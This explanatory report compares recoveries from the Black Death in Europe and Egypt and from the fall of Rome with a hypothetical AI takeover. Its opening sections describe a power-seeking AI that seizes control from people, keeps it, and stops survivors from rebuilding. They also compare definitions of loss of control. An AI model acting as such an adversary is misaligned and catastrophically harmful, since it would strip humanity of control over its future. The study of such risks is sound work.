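# How populations and civilizations recovered from past catastrophes, and what this implies about AI takeover

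## What counts as recovery, and why it matters for AI risk

Plague, famine, war and the collapse of states have many times killed a large share of a region's people, or left them alive but destroyed what they had built. Most of those regions regained their populations, some within a few decades and others over centuries, though the societies that emerged were not always like the earlier ones. Historians, economists and archaeologists study these episodes for their own sake. Researchers on existential risk, the risk of an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, also use them as a historical baseline to compare with a danger that nobody has yet faced.

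One such danger is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world from people and keep it. Several writers argue that the baseline is a poor guide here because past catastrophes, such as epidemics and invasions, ended and left the survivors with the land and ruins to themselves. An AI in control would remain, using the land, energy and materials that rebuilding requires, and it could stop any survivors whose rebuilding threatened it. *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, a page on AISafety.info, a website written by specialists and volunteers, says that nature could reclaim the cities after a nuclear war, but an AI would go on competing with wildlife for sunlight and atoms. Another page on the site, *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, accepts that remote populations might live through an attack because they would pose no threat, at least as long as they did not start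 to rebuild civilization. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the international obligation to regulate AI, concludes that humanity may have only one chance to get the technology right.

### Passive hazards and adversaries

The argument depends on whether the harm comes from a passive hazard or an adversary. A passive hazard, such as a germ or an eruption, has no aims and does not plan against people's efforts to rebuild. An adversary is an agent that notices rebuilding and can act to stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) illustrates the difference with contamination from a nuclear reactor, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI system would be trying to spread, perhaps with more intelligence than the people opposing it.

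Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to the AI case than fallout is, because they are built to copy themselves, but says they too lack the relevant kind of agency. A plague bacterium can evolve resistance to a drug, but it cannot learn that a town has reopened its market and decide to close it.

A passive threat can still last a long time. Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapsed civilization would stagnate, in a draft from 2019 and 2020, and warned that parts of it are probably wrong. By the time it was published, Rodriguez had grown more pessimistic, mostly because extreme climate change might keep temperatures high for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming harder than it was for the first farmers. An invading army can notice rebuilding and burn it down. But wars end, and a victor may want the loser's farms working again, whereas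 the AI claim concerns an adversary that never leaves.

### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

A loss is unrecoverable if humanity never regains its former capacities or control over its future. Extinction qualifies, but definitions of it differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, defined it as fewer than 5,000 survivors, as *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* notes. Under that rule, humanity would count as extinct if only 4,000 people survived, even if the population later regrew.

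Collapse is a large and lasting fall in political organization, production, trade and technical capacity, with or without mass death. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes several paths survivors might take: rebuilding farming and then industry, remaining at a lower level, or dying out in a second catastrophe. A region can stay poor for centuries and still recover, so Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim that a collapse is permanent needs a reason, other than its duration, why recovery would stay out of reach.

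Lasting loss of control is different again, because it need not kill anyone. People could remain numerous and materially prosperous while permanently losing any real influence over civilization's future, and population and income data would not reveal the loss.

Writers disagree about whether loss of control is permanent by definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition includes cases where recovery is possible, even if it costs a great deal. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat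 the loss as irreversible, while an earlier edition of the international report suggests that no clear path back exists. Their own scale, which grades events by severity and persistence, distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which is hard but possible to contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

If "loss of control" includes irreversibility, then no one can recover from it by definition, and the historical record has no bearing on the question. It is more useful to describe a takeover without saying how it ends, and then examine the claim that it would be permanent.

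Some notation from Sienicki and Sienicki shows where history could enter. Let p be the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe brought about by AI, and let Q be the probability that, given such a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The probability of a catastrophe that ends in one of those outcomes is then

p × (1 − Q)

To take invented numbers, if p is 10% and Q is 90%, the result is 1%. If Q is only 10%, the result is 9%. Past recoveries are evidence about Q for plagues and wars. Those who call a takeover unrecoverable are saying that its Q is close to zero, whatever the figure for plagues. (A gradual loss of control with no catastrophe along the way needs a separate term, which the formula omits.)

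### Which quantity comes back

In this report, recovery means that a stated quantity has returned to its level before the catastrophe. We name the quantity each time because population, output per person, political organization and technical capacity can change at different speeds and even in opposite directions.

Output per person may rise as population falls, because fewer people share the same land and tools. Rodriguez reports that some historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death had up to twice the resources they had before, but also cites research that found the gains were short-lived. Political organization can disappear permanently while villages continue farming. Technical capacity, meaning what a society knows how to make and do, can disappear without much loss of life. One island community in Vanuatu, for example, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations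 and could no longer leave. These quantities also depend on one another. Under China's Song dynasty, iron output and farm yields grew so fast that some economic historians see the beginnings of an industrial revolution, which stalled when the dynasty fell in the thirteenth century.

As Baum and colleagues point out, which of them deserves the most attention depends partly on ethics. Someone who values total well-being will care much more about population size than someone who values average well-being.

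Recovery time also depends on the level a population has to reach. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared prehistoric population downturns across 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population size, on the reasoning that more people leave more datable remains. As Jehn explains in *how long until recovery after collapse*, the team fitted a long-run trend to each population and measured the downturns against it. Most populations took between 100 and 500 years to return to the trend, and the longest recovery took 2,000. Where the trend is rising, this is a stricter test than a return to the old level, because a population that regains its former size two centuries later is still below the trend.

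A much weaker standard is relative recovery, in which harder-hit places catch up with less-hit places. Suppose an epidemic kills 60,000 people in one town of 100,000 and 20,000 in another of the same size, leaving 40,000 and 80,000. Then 20,000 people move from the second town to the first, drawn by empty houses and unfilled jobs, so both towns have 60,000. The harder-hit town has fully recovered relative to its neighbour, but the region still has only 120,000 of its original 200,000 people, the same number as when the epidemic ended. An economist who compared the two towns' growth with their death rates would correctly find a strong rebound in the harder-hit town, but would be wrong to conclude that the region had recovered. Returning to the old total would take another 80,000 people, through births or migration from outside the region.

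### How long regrowth takes

For population there is a simple formula. If N1 survivors increase at a steady yearly rate r, then after t years they number N1 multiplied by e^(rt). Setting this equal to the old population, N0, and solving for t gives

t = ln(N0/N1) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a catastrophe kills 40% of the people. Then N0/N1 is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and its logarithm is about 0.51. At growth of 0.2% a year, regrowth takes 0.51/0.002, or about 255 years. At 1% a year it takes about 51. If the catastrophe kills 99%, N0/N1 is 100, its logarithm is about 4.6, and regrowth at 1% takes about 460 years.

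| Share of people lost | Years to regrow at 0.2% a year | Years to regrow at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 255 | 51 |
| 90% | 1,150 | 230 |
| 99% | 2,300 | 460 |

The growth rate can matter more than the death toll. A population that loses 40% and grows at 0.2% a year needs longer to recover than one that loses 90% and grows at 1%. Because the formula contains a logarithm, each further tenfold cut in survivors adds 230 years at 1% growth. At that rate, a world of eight billion people reduced to 8,000 would be back to eight billion in less than 1,400 years.

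That last figure is not very reliable, because very small populations can die out through bad luck, inbreeding or internal strife before they have time to grow. Baum and colleagues report estimates of the smallest viable human population that range from 150 to 40,000, so the true minimum is very uncertain. They add that the number that matters is how many people live near enough to one another to have children together, not the worldwide total. For example, 8,000 survivors split evenly among 40 distant shelters would be 40 separate populations of 200.

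Larger populations escape this problem, but the formula still assumes that nothing else goes wrong. At 0.2% a year, a population grows by about 10.5% in half a century. If an epidemic kills a tenth of the people every fifty years, it wipes out that gain and the population never recovers. The same epidemics would only slow a population growing at 1%, which would take about 65 years instead of 51 to recover from a 40% loss. However, Riris and colleagues found some evidence that populations that had been through frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered from them more readily. Jehn infers that modern civilization might recover more slowly because it has been through few such downturns, but that is a large extrapolation from prehistoric farmers, herders and foragers.

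Land also limits recovery. Survivors usually have plenty of it at first, so the population can grow quickly. As it grows, people have to farm poorer land, and growth slows. If the catastrophe has ruined soils or changed the climate, the land may support fewer people than before, and the population will then stop short of N0 however fast it grew at first. Better farming methods would let the land support more people, but Rodriguez describes how a small population can be trapped without them. Fewer people produce fewer new ideas, and farmers who grow barely enough to eat will not risk a harvest on an untested method.

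The formula also leaves out skills. Rodriguez cites an argument by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich that most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, as a photocopy is slightly worse than the original. In a large population, a few pupils surpass the teacher and others copy them. A small population may have no such pupils, in which case its crafts decay from one generation to the next. Rodriguez expects books and abandoned machines to make up for much of this loss, but concedes that some skills pass only from person to person. Even with that help, a population could return to its old size long before it recovered its ancestors' skills.

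The historical cases differ in what people lost. The Black Death, the Thirty Years' War in Germany and the Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870 mainly took lives. Two much older episodes, both disputed, may have done the same. Bombing in the Second World War killed people and destroyed buildings. The end of Roman rule in western Europe broke up a state and the trade that depended on it, and Greece lost the knowledge of writing after the Bronze Age.

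## Europe and Egypt after the Black Death

The Black Death was a plague epidemic that reached Sicily in October 1347 and had killed about 40% of Europe's people by 1352. It struck Egypt in the same years. In both places, the survivors kept their buildings, tools and farmland, and the disease returned many times over the following centuries. Europe had regained its old population by about 1600, and incomes in some regions eventually rose permanently. Egypt's irrigation system decayed, and its economy declined with it.

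The bacterium *Yersinia pestis* causes plague. It lives in rodents, and fleas carry it to people. About 70% of the people who caught it in the fourteenth century died, usually within ten days. Physicians had no treatment, and no city used quarantine until 1377.

In their research review *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) call the plague a comparatively "pure" shock to population. It killed people but left equipment, buildings, roads, livestock and land intact. Many written records also survived, and most of what historians know about the death toll comes from parish registers, wills, tax documents and court rolls.

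### An uncertain death toll

The 40% figure is at the cautious end of the usual range, which runs up to 60%. Estimates for whole countries are about 50% for Italy and 55% for England, but between 20% and 35% for the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal. Neighbouring towns could differ as much as countries. Trento lost about 80% of its people and nearby Verona about 45%, while Venice lost 60% and Milan 15%.

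These numbers come from places that kept good records, and historians have often assumed that other places suffered about as badly. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues used pollen to test that assumption in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (2022). Lakes and wetlands collect pollen in layers that scientists can date. If half the farm workers in a region die, the survivors sow less grain, so less cereal pollen settles in the mud. Shrubs and young trees take over the abandoned fields within five to ten years, and their pollen increases.

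The team grouped 1,634 pollen samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries into 21 regions and compared the centuries before and after the plague. They first checked the method on Sweden and Poland, where payments of a papal tax independently indicate population trends. Cereal pollen showed a sharp fall in farming in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In much of central and eastern Europe, Ireland and Iberia, farming continued or expanded.

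The pollen evidence is hard to square with a uniform death toll of half the population, but it doesn't provide a better total, because nobody has a way to convert pollen percentages into numbers of deaths. The samples are on average 58 years apart, so later outbreaks may account for some of the decline they show. The study also had too few good sites in the Low Countries and in central and northern England, where the written evidence is strong. And cereal pollen could have stayed steady despite many deaths if newcomers took over the land of those who died.

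The evidence conflicts most for Spain. Written sources suggest it lost half or more of its people, but pollen from Iberia shows little sign of a collapse in farming. If the pollen is the better guide there and in the east, Europe lost less than 40% of its people but took just as long to return to its old population.

### How the worst-hit cities caught up

The most detailed evidence on recovery is about cities. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) examines whether cities that lost more people stayed smaller. It uses populations and death rates for 165 cities, which held 60% of western Europe's urban population in 1300.

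Estimating the death rates took some guesswork. For 114 of the cities, the sources give a percentage. For 25 they give only a description, and the economists counted "spared" as 5%, "high" as 50% and "decimated" as 80%. Another 21 rates come from counts of people who died or fled, which the economists divided by 1.2 to allow for those who fled and never came back. The last five come from death rates among the clergy, which the economists divided by 1.08 because clergy died at a slightly higher rate than other people. Dropping any of these groups made little difference to the results.

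They then fitted the equation

growth of a city's population = α + β × (the city's death rate) + ε

where growth is the percentage change since 1300, α is a constant, β is the effect of mortality, and ε is everything else that made cities differ. Larger cities count for more. A β of −1 means that a city with a death rate ten points higher than another's has also grown by ten points less, so the gap the plague opened is still there. A β of 0 means that the gap has closed.

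| Period | β | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300–1400 | −0.87 | 0.28 | −1.42 to −0.32 |
| 1300–1500 | −0.28 | 0.38 | −1.02 to 0.46 |
| 1300–1600 | 0.36 | 0.80 | −1.21 to 1.93 |
| 1300–1750 | 0.85 | 1.17 | −1.44 to 3.14 |

By 1400, a city where plague killed 60% of the population had typically grown by about 35 percentage points less than one where it killed 20%, a difference equal to most of the 40-point gap in their death rates. The difference in growth had fallen to about 11 points by 1500 and was no longer detectable by 1600.

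The finding of "no detectable penalty" is only weak evidence of recovery, because the range for 1600 is so wide that it just includes −1, which would mean no catching up at all. The evidence is stronger when the economists add cities by assigning them the death rate of the nearest documented city within 50 kilometres. This brings the sample for 1600 to 286 cities and gives a β of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.59. The range then excludes −1, but the result relies on death rates taken from other cities. At the level of whole states or countries, the estimates for 1600 are negative and far too imprecise to show whether populations recovered.

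β also measures the plague's effect only if death rates were unrelated to cities' growth prospects. If the plague had been worst in cities that were already declining, β would include decline that would have happened anyway. Jedwab and colleagues found no relation between a city's death rate and its size or access to trade in 1300. The worst-hit cities had not been growing more slowly before the plague either, though earlier figures exist for only 93 cities.

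The disease was deadliest at first, so cities infected early tended to have higher death rates. Cities infected a month after Messina, the Sicilian port where the plague landed, had death rates 39 percentage points higher than cities infected three years after it. Messina was only the 55th largest city in Europe, and the ships that infected it came from Kaffa, a Genoese colony in Crimea. The plague could just as easily have travelled from the Black Sea up the Danube to Vienna. Death rates also depended on the season, because fleas are most active in summer.

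The economists used these accidents of timing and distance to isolate the part of mortality most due to chance. Their three methods gave estimates of −1.07, −1.20 and −0.93 for 1300–1400, all close to the original −0.87. For 1600, none of the three estimates differed significantly from zero.

These estimates measure only how cities recovered relative to one another. Anything that affected all the cities equally goes into α and doesn't change β. If every city in Europe had been a fifth smaller in 1600 than before the plague, regardless of how many people it had lost, β would still be zero. The regression alone therefore can't support the paper's claim that cities on average regained their old populations within two centuries, which requires the population figures themselves.

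Cities refilled mostly through immigration. Barcelona lost 36% of its people but was back to its old size in about five years, Lübeck in ten and Venice in twenty-five. Births alone could not have done this, because they would have had to exceed deaths by more than 30 per thousand people every year, a rate unknown before the twentieth century, and in medieval cities deaths usually exceeded births. York admitted several times its usual number of freemen in the plague year. Orvieto, in central Italy, offered immigrants citizenship and ten years free of taxes and military service.

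Many of the migrants left villages, and more than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. Across 28 English counties, Jedwab and colleagues found more deserted villages where the plague had killed fewer people, especially far from towns. Peasants in lightly hit districts were apparently leaving poor land for better wages and vacant places in districts the plague had hit harder. Part of the apparent recovery in some places therefore came from people leaving others.

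### Harbours, roads and trade networks

Some cities never recovered. Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 people before the plague and 3,000 in 1377. Narbonne shrank to insignificance, and York declined despite its new freemen. But Hamburg and Liège grew rapidly. Florence's recovery is less clear, because Jedwab and colleagues write in their review both that it happened within thirty years and that it took many centuries.

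To find out what distinguished these cities, the economists let the effect of mortality vary with a city's characteristics. Some of these were locational fundamentals, which are lasting advantages of a place such as good soil, a river or a harbour. Others were sunk investments, things already built that survivors can use without paying for them again. Roman roads are the clearest example, since many were paved with stone and still in use a thousand years later.

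Among cities with similar death rates, coastal ones recovered faster. Members of the Hanseatic League, a trading network of northern European towns, also recovered faster in the first fifty years. Cities where major roads crossed had an advantage by 1500, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Rivers began to matter in the seventeenth century, perhaps because governments and merchants were by then investing in river transport and canals. Land suited to grazing slowed a city's recovery in the sixteenth century, possibly because sheep farming needs few workers.

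With 165 cities and 23 variables in the equation, some of these results could be flukes. It counts in their favour that land suited to potatoes had no significant effect on recovery in the first three centuries but a clear one by 1700, by which time Europeans were growing potatoes widely.

Higher wages probably drove the recovery. A good harbour still needs dockers after half of them have died, so the remaining dockers can ask for more money, and their wages attract others. The authors found no sign that a city had to keep a certain size to recover, even though large cities offer more customers, suppliers and specialised jobs. Cities with more survivors did not recover faster, and neither did cities with better access to surviving markets. This suggests that the plague did not leave most cities too small to recover. But the model predicts that Venice, Naples, Cologne and Marseille would have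 dropped far down the ranking of cities without their harbours, rivers and roads.

Migration depended on people being free to move. Where serfdom lasted until the end of the eighteenth century, hard-hit cities recovered more slowly during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. They also had no help from governments, unlike the bombed cities of the Second World War to which economists often compare them.

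### Why Europe's total took until 1600

Europe as a whole regained its pre-plague population around 1600, two and a half centuries after the epidemic. By the regrowth formula given earlier, recovering from 60% of the old population in that time takes average growth of about 0.2% a year.

The growth was not steady. In many parts of Europe the population kept falling until about 1450. If it was at 60% of its old level that year, it must have grown by about 0.34% a year to recover fully by 1600, and faster if it had fallen lower.

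England illustrates the delay, although the figures are rough. It had around 5 million people in 1300 and around 3 million in 1500, so about 150 years after the Black Death its population was still two-fifths smaller than in 1300. Jedwab and colleagues cite an estimate of about a million serfs in 1400, or 35% of the population, which implies a total of about 2.9 million. This suggests that England's population hardly grew during the fifteenth century.

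Part of the explanation is that plague kept returning. A second major outbreak came in the late 1350s and early 1360s, and epidemics continued in Europe until the early eighteenth century. Most of them struck only a few cities at a time and killed far fewer people than the Black Death, although the Italian outbreak of the 1630s was unusually severe. Even these smaller epidemics could hold the population down because, as calculated earlier, losing a tenth of the people every fifty years is enough to cancel growth of 0.2% a year.

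The later outbreaks fit the pattern of a passive hazard. As towns regained population, more people were within reach of the next epidemic, but there is no sign that the disease disproportionately hit the places that had suffered most and were rebuilding. Jedwab and colleagues found no correlation between a city's losses in 1347–1352 and its later plagues.

High death rates in towns may have slowed regrowth too. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth built a model in which survivors have more to spend and buy more manufactured goods. Towns make those goods, so more people move there, and crowding and disease kill them sooner. Frequent wars and returning plague add to the deaths. The population therefore stays low for longer, and incomes stay high.

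The effect could be large even though few people lived in towns. By 1600, about 13% of western Europeans lived in places of more than 1,000 people, up from 8% before the plague. Suppose, for illustration, that deaths in those places exceeded births by 1% a year. That would reduce the growth of the whole population by 0.13 percentage points a year, which is a lot when growth was only about 0.2%. As evidence for the model, Jedwab and colleagues report that countries with higher plague mortality urbanized more by 1750. They also point out that Europe's urban share rose only about 5 percentage points between 1300 and 1750, compared with 25 points in industrial Europe between 1750 and 1910.

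Late marriage is a third possible reason the population recovered slowly. In north-western Europe many women worked as servants or labourers before marrying, and a woman had about one fewer child for every two years she delayed marriage. Voigtländer and Voth argue that the plague strengthened this custom. With fewer workers and plenty of land, landlords turned ploughed fields into pasture. Ploughing favoured men's upper-body strength, but women could tend animals, so the change gave them more paid work and a reason to marry later.

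The historian Judith Bennett found similar marriage habits among poorer English people a century before the plague, which is a problem for the stronger versions of this argument. Tracy Dennison and Sheilagh Ogilvie object to the further claim that late marriage made north-western Europe rich, because it was just as common in parts of central Europe that stagnated, and women in England married younger than women in some other late-marrying regions. Late marriage may still have slowed the return of population, but these objections make it hard to say how much of the delay the Black Death caused by changing when people married.

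Farmland took even longer to recover. In the countries covered by the city study, about two-thirds of the land was in use in 1300. That share fell by 15 percentage points by 1400 and did not return to its old level until 1800. These figures are reconstructed partly from population estimates, so they can't independently confirm those estimates. They suggest that Europe in 1600 could feed as many people as before the plague without farming all of its old fields.

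### Labour scarcity and wages

A slow return of population had advantages for the people who lived through it. The usual explanation comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth tends to cancel out gains in income. Land is fixed, so when there are fewer workers, each has more to farm and can leave the worst fields unused. Output per worker rises, and landlords have to compete for tenants and labourers. Higher incomes then allow people to have more children, or keep more of them alive, until the population has grown back and incomes have fallen again.

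The economists David Weil and Joshua Wilde give a formula for the size of the first effect. Let s be the share of people who survive, and let φ be the share of income that comes from land and other natural resources. Then, if workers and capital can replace land fairly easily (an "elasticity of substitution" of 2), income per person changes by a factor of

[(1 − φ) + φ/√s]²

If 60% of people survive and φ is 75%, income per person rises by about 48%. If φ is 30%, a figure typical of poor countries today, it rises by only 18%. Even in the first case, total output falls by about 11%, because 0.6 times as many people each produce 1.48 times as much.

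The gain took time to arrive. Crops rotted in the fields, trade broke down and prices jumped. English real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fell by about 20% in the first two years. Consumer prices rose by 27% between 1348 and 1350, while the government limited pay. Real wages returned to their pre-plague level only in the 1380s, kept rising until the middle of the fifteenth century, and then fell as the population grew. In Florence, unskilled building workers did better straight away, with a rise of 87% in two years. Farm labourers around the city lost out because the authorities held down their pay while food became more expensive.

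Wages may also overstate how well people were doing. The English records mostly cover building workers and labourers on large farms, and they list pay rates but not how many days anyone worked. By the mid-fifteenth century there were about 40 holidays a year that did not fall on a Sunday, compared with 20 to 27 before the plague. Some historians think people chose to take part of their gains as free time. John Hatcher disagrees and doubts that an ordinary labourer could find work all year at the high recorded rates. Estimated output per person in England also rose, but by less than wages.

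Spain fits the Malthusian account badly. Its output per person fell after the plague and was still falling at the end of the fourteenth century. It was already short of workers relative to its land, so losing more of them did little to relieve overcrowding and made markets smaller. In what economists call the Smithian view, after Adam Smith, a large market lets people specialise, so a town that loses half its customers may no longer support a specialist weaver or a regular merchant ship. Both effects presumably occurred everywhere, with the Malthusian one stronger in northern Italy, where wages and output per person rose together.

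In northern Italy, wages and incomes began to fall once the population recovered in the sixteenth century, and they kept falling until the nineteenth. As Malthus would predict, the population's recovery helped to undo the earlier gains in income. England's incomes also fell back, but in the seventeenth century they began a lasting rise even as the population grew. England and the Netherlands both overtook Italy.

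Jedwab and colleagues discuss several reasons for the difference, including growing trade, new techniques, late marriage and the rules under which people worked. The evidence is not enough to rank them with confidence, but labour rules did differ clearly between western and eastern Europe. Scarce labour gives landlords a reason to force workers to stay, but it also gives workers better places to flee to. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Western Europe had many towns that needed workers, while eastern Europe had fewer and smaller towns, and landlords there introduced or tightened serfdom after 1500.

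English landlords first tried coercion. Limits on wages held fairly well in the 1350s, but any landlord with unharvested fields had a reason to ignore them and pay more. Peasants who disliked their terms left. England had about 2 million serfs in 1300 and only a few thousand by 1500. By then, English society had regained neither its old population nor its old institutions, and most peasants would not have wanted those institutions back.

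### Why Egypt's irrigation decayed

In Egypt, the same disease left survivors worse off. The plague arrived in 1347 on a ship full of corpses that drifted into Alexandria. According to the chronicler al-Maqrizi, some 7,000 people a day were dying in Cairo at the peak, and in parts of the Nile Delta "no one was left to gather the crops". Historians count 28 further outbreaks between 1349 and 1517. In Cairo alone, the outbreak of 1430 killed about 90,000 people and the outbreak of 1460 killed about 70,000. Plague kept returning to Egypt until 1894, long after it had disappeared from Europe.

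Borsch (2014), in *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt*, argues that these losses ruined the irrigation system and, as a result, the economy. Egypt had almost no rain, so farmers relied on the Nile's flood. Each autumn the river rose by about seven metres, and canals carried the floodwater into huge basins enclosed by earth dikes. The water stood there for about six weeks, soaking the ground and leaving fertile mud. Then the farmers drained it back into the river and sowed their winter crop.

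The annual flood that watered the fields also damaged the canals and dikes. It left 0.5 to 1.5 metres of silt in the canals, and people had to cut openings in the dikes to let the water in and out. Every spring, workers dug out the silt and closed the gaps with mud and straw. Repairing a single large dike took 100 men and 50 oxen five months, according to one medieval source, and the Delta had perhaps 350 such dikes.

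Villages maintained their own small irrigation channels. The state ran the larger system that connected villages to one another and to the river, and fifteenth-century writers say it needed 120,000 labourers, 50,000 in Upper Egypt and 70,000 in the Delta. Borsch finds this believable because it matches nineteenth-century figures. In 1879, for example, 120,000 men worked for 152 days and moved 29 million cubic metres of earth. Maintaining the system also took about a quarter of the yearly revenue from the estates that the Mamluks, Egypt's ruling soldiers, held in return for service.

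These costs did not shrink with the population. An English village that lost half its people could abandon its worst fields and farm the rest as before, but a canal that had served ten villages needed almost as much digging when it served six. If revenue fell by 40%, in line with population, maintenance that had taken 25% of it would take about 42%. When landholders and officials failed to pay, some fields went dry, others flooded, and harvests shrank further. Some ruined farmers turned to banditry, which made later repairs even harder. Borsch dates the ruin of the irrigation system to the century and a half after the Black Death.

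Egypt's canals and Europe's Roman roads were both sunk investments, but a paved road can survive decades of neglect, while a canal that silts up by a metre a year keeps its value only if people keep dredging it.

The argument depends on heavy losses in the countryside, for which chroniclers left only scattered reports. Borsch therefore took the curve of daily deaths in Cairo and scaled it down to the daily figures recorded for provincial towns. This gave 4,652 deaths for Minuf al-Ulya in 1407, close to the 4,400 in the chronicle. It gave about 10,000 for al-Mahalla al-Kubra in 1460, in a town that probably began with between 20,000 and 40,000 people. The method assumes that epidemics in small towns rose and fell as they did in the capital, and Borsch could check it in only a couple of places. Still, the results agree with a separate study of archives, which concluded that rural Egypt lost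 more than 40% of its people between 1347 and 1517. An older estimate for Egypt as a whole was one-third.

A lack of workers may not explain the decay on its own. Rural Egypt had millions of inhabitants, and even after losing 40% of them it should have been able to find 120,000 men. The villages also needed labour for their own channels, so the total burden was heavier. But the shortage seems to have been at least as much a failure to pay and organise workers as an absolute lack of them.

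Under the Mamluks, holders of Egyptian estates could not pass them on to their children, and the provincial dike inspectors changed every year, so neither had much reason to spend money on works that would benefit a successor. English landlords lived on their estates, as Borsch pointed out in an earlier book, and the loss of workers directly reduced their income. If Egypt's institutions were the weak point, a different regime might have kept the canals open after the same epidemic.

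Other historians have stressed different causes of Egypt's decline, such as corruption and the disorder that followed a switch to copper money. Eliyahu Ashtor blamed high wages for the loss of the textile trade to Europe, but wages rose in Europe too, and other researchers have found that real wages in Cairo fell. That fall supports Borsch's argument, since scarce workers should have become better paid unless something was also making them less productive, but it does not show that failing irrigation was the cause. Egypt also had major outbreaks more often than most European regions, and with only two places to compare, it is difficult to separate the effects of decaying canals from those of more frequent plague.

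Egypt later reversed the decay. In the nineteenth century, it was again maintaining irrigation works on the old scale, while plague was still present in the country. Borsch uses figures from this period to check the medieval ones.

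## Western Europe after the Roman Empire

In AD 400, one Roman emperor ruled western Europe and north-west Africa from Italy, and another ruled the eastern Mediterranean from Constantinople. By 500 there was no western emperor, and Gothic, Frankish, Vandal and other kings held the provinces. Most of the region lost its mass-produced goods, and its largest cities shrank. Some of what people had lost came back within three centuries, and some took more than a thousand years. The western empire never returned, but western Europe eventually became far richer than Rome had been.

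The western government failed in stages, largely because it ran out of money. It lost Britain around 410. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage, and with it the North African provinces that supplied much of the government's revenue and the city of Rome's grain. With less revenue the emperors could pay fewer soldiers, so they lost more provinces. In 476 the army commander Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy. The eastern empire kept its tax system and survived until 1453.

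The new kings mostly supported their soldiers with land instead of pay, so they needed less tax revenue, and the Roman land tax dwindled over the next two centuries. The historian Chris Wickham argues in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005) that long-distance trade in cheap, bulky goods declined along with it. The state had paid ships to carry grain and oil to Rome and the armies, and merchants could add pots to these cargoes. Once the state stopped paying for the voyages, few customers could afford the full cost of shipping pots by sea.

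### Indicators of the decline

The size of the fall and the date of recovery depend heavily on the measure used. European lead pollution, as recorded in Greenland's ice, was back at its Roman level before 800, but the city of Rome did not regain its ancient population until the twentieth century.

| Indicator | Size of the fall | When the old level returned |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday pottery in the western provinces | Most mass production and long-distance trade ended | Perhaps the 14th century |
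| Coinage in Britain | No new coins after 402 | Silver coins again around 700 |
| Population of the city of Rome | From about a million to a few tens of thousands | 1930s |
| Cattle size in north-east Spain | Smaller animals from the late Roman period | No agreed date |
| Lead in Greenland ice | About two-thirds | Late 8th century, briefly |
| Lead index from European peat | From 122 to 42 | 1300–1500 |
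| Morris's index of social development | From 43.3 to 28.5 | Early 18th century |

Pottery is the best evidence for everyday goods, because broken pots survive in huge numbers and their shape and clay show when and where they were made. In *The Fall of Rome* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins describes a north Italian peasant who might eat off tableware from near Naples, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. Monte Testaccio, a hill in Rome, is made of discarded oil jars. The historian Ian Morris puts their number at 25 million in *Social Development* (2010), while *The end of the world as they knew it*, a Times Higher Education review of Ward-Perkins's book, gives 53 million.

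By the seventh century, the standard vessel in northern Italy was a plain round cooking pot, once one type among many. North African potters kept exporting tableware until late in that century, but to fewer and fewer places. Ward-Perkins admits that the fall in the quantity of pottery is very hard to prove, although excavators may find huge quantities of Roman sherds on a site and only a few boxes from the centuries after. Wood rots, so a switch from clay vessels to wooden barrels and bowls can look like a loss of trade.

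Between 200 and 700, houses of wood and clay replaced larger ones of stone and brick, streets turned to mud, and aqueducts stopped working. The strategist Edward Luttwak, whom Morris quotes with approval, thinks such comforts took a thousand years to return, if they ever did. But people can build in wood out of taste as well as poverty, and Ward-Perkins accepts that Britain may have stopped building in mortared stone partly because its culture changed.

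Coins, especially small copper ones, show whether people used money for everyday purchases. Porreca's *Review of Bryan Ward-Perkins’ The Fall of Rome* lists them with pottery and popular literacy as the book's main evidence. Chemistry World reports that the supply of new coins in Britain stopped after 402. Their absence may make the decline in trade look larger than it was, because the Roman state made coins largely to pay soldiers and officials, and villagers could still trade by barter or on credit after those payments stopped.

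The city of Rome's population is the least representative indicator. The state had kept Rome at around a million people by shipping in food, and emperors had moved to other capitals before the western empire ended. Once the shipments stopped, the surrounding countryside could not feed so many people. London reached a million early in the nineteenth century, so western Europe could support a city of that size more than a hundred years before Rome reached a million again.

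Cattle size gives indirect evidence about farming, because well-fed and carefully bred herds produce bigger animals. *Pre-Roman improvements to agricultural production* recounts that livestock had been shrinking for millennia when Roman conquest reversed the trend from Spain to the Netherlands. According to *Resilience and livestock adaptations to demographic growth and technological change*, cattle in north-east Spain got bigger until the early Empire and then got smaller, so the decline began while the western empire still existed. Smaller cattle don't necessarily mean hungrier people, because a farmer feeding one household may prefer an animal that eats less.

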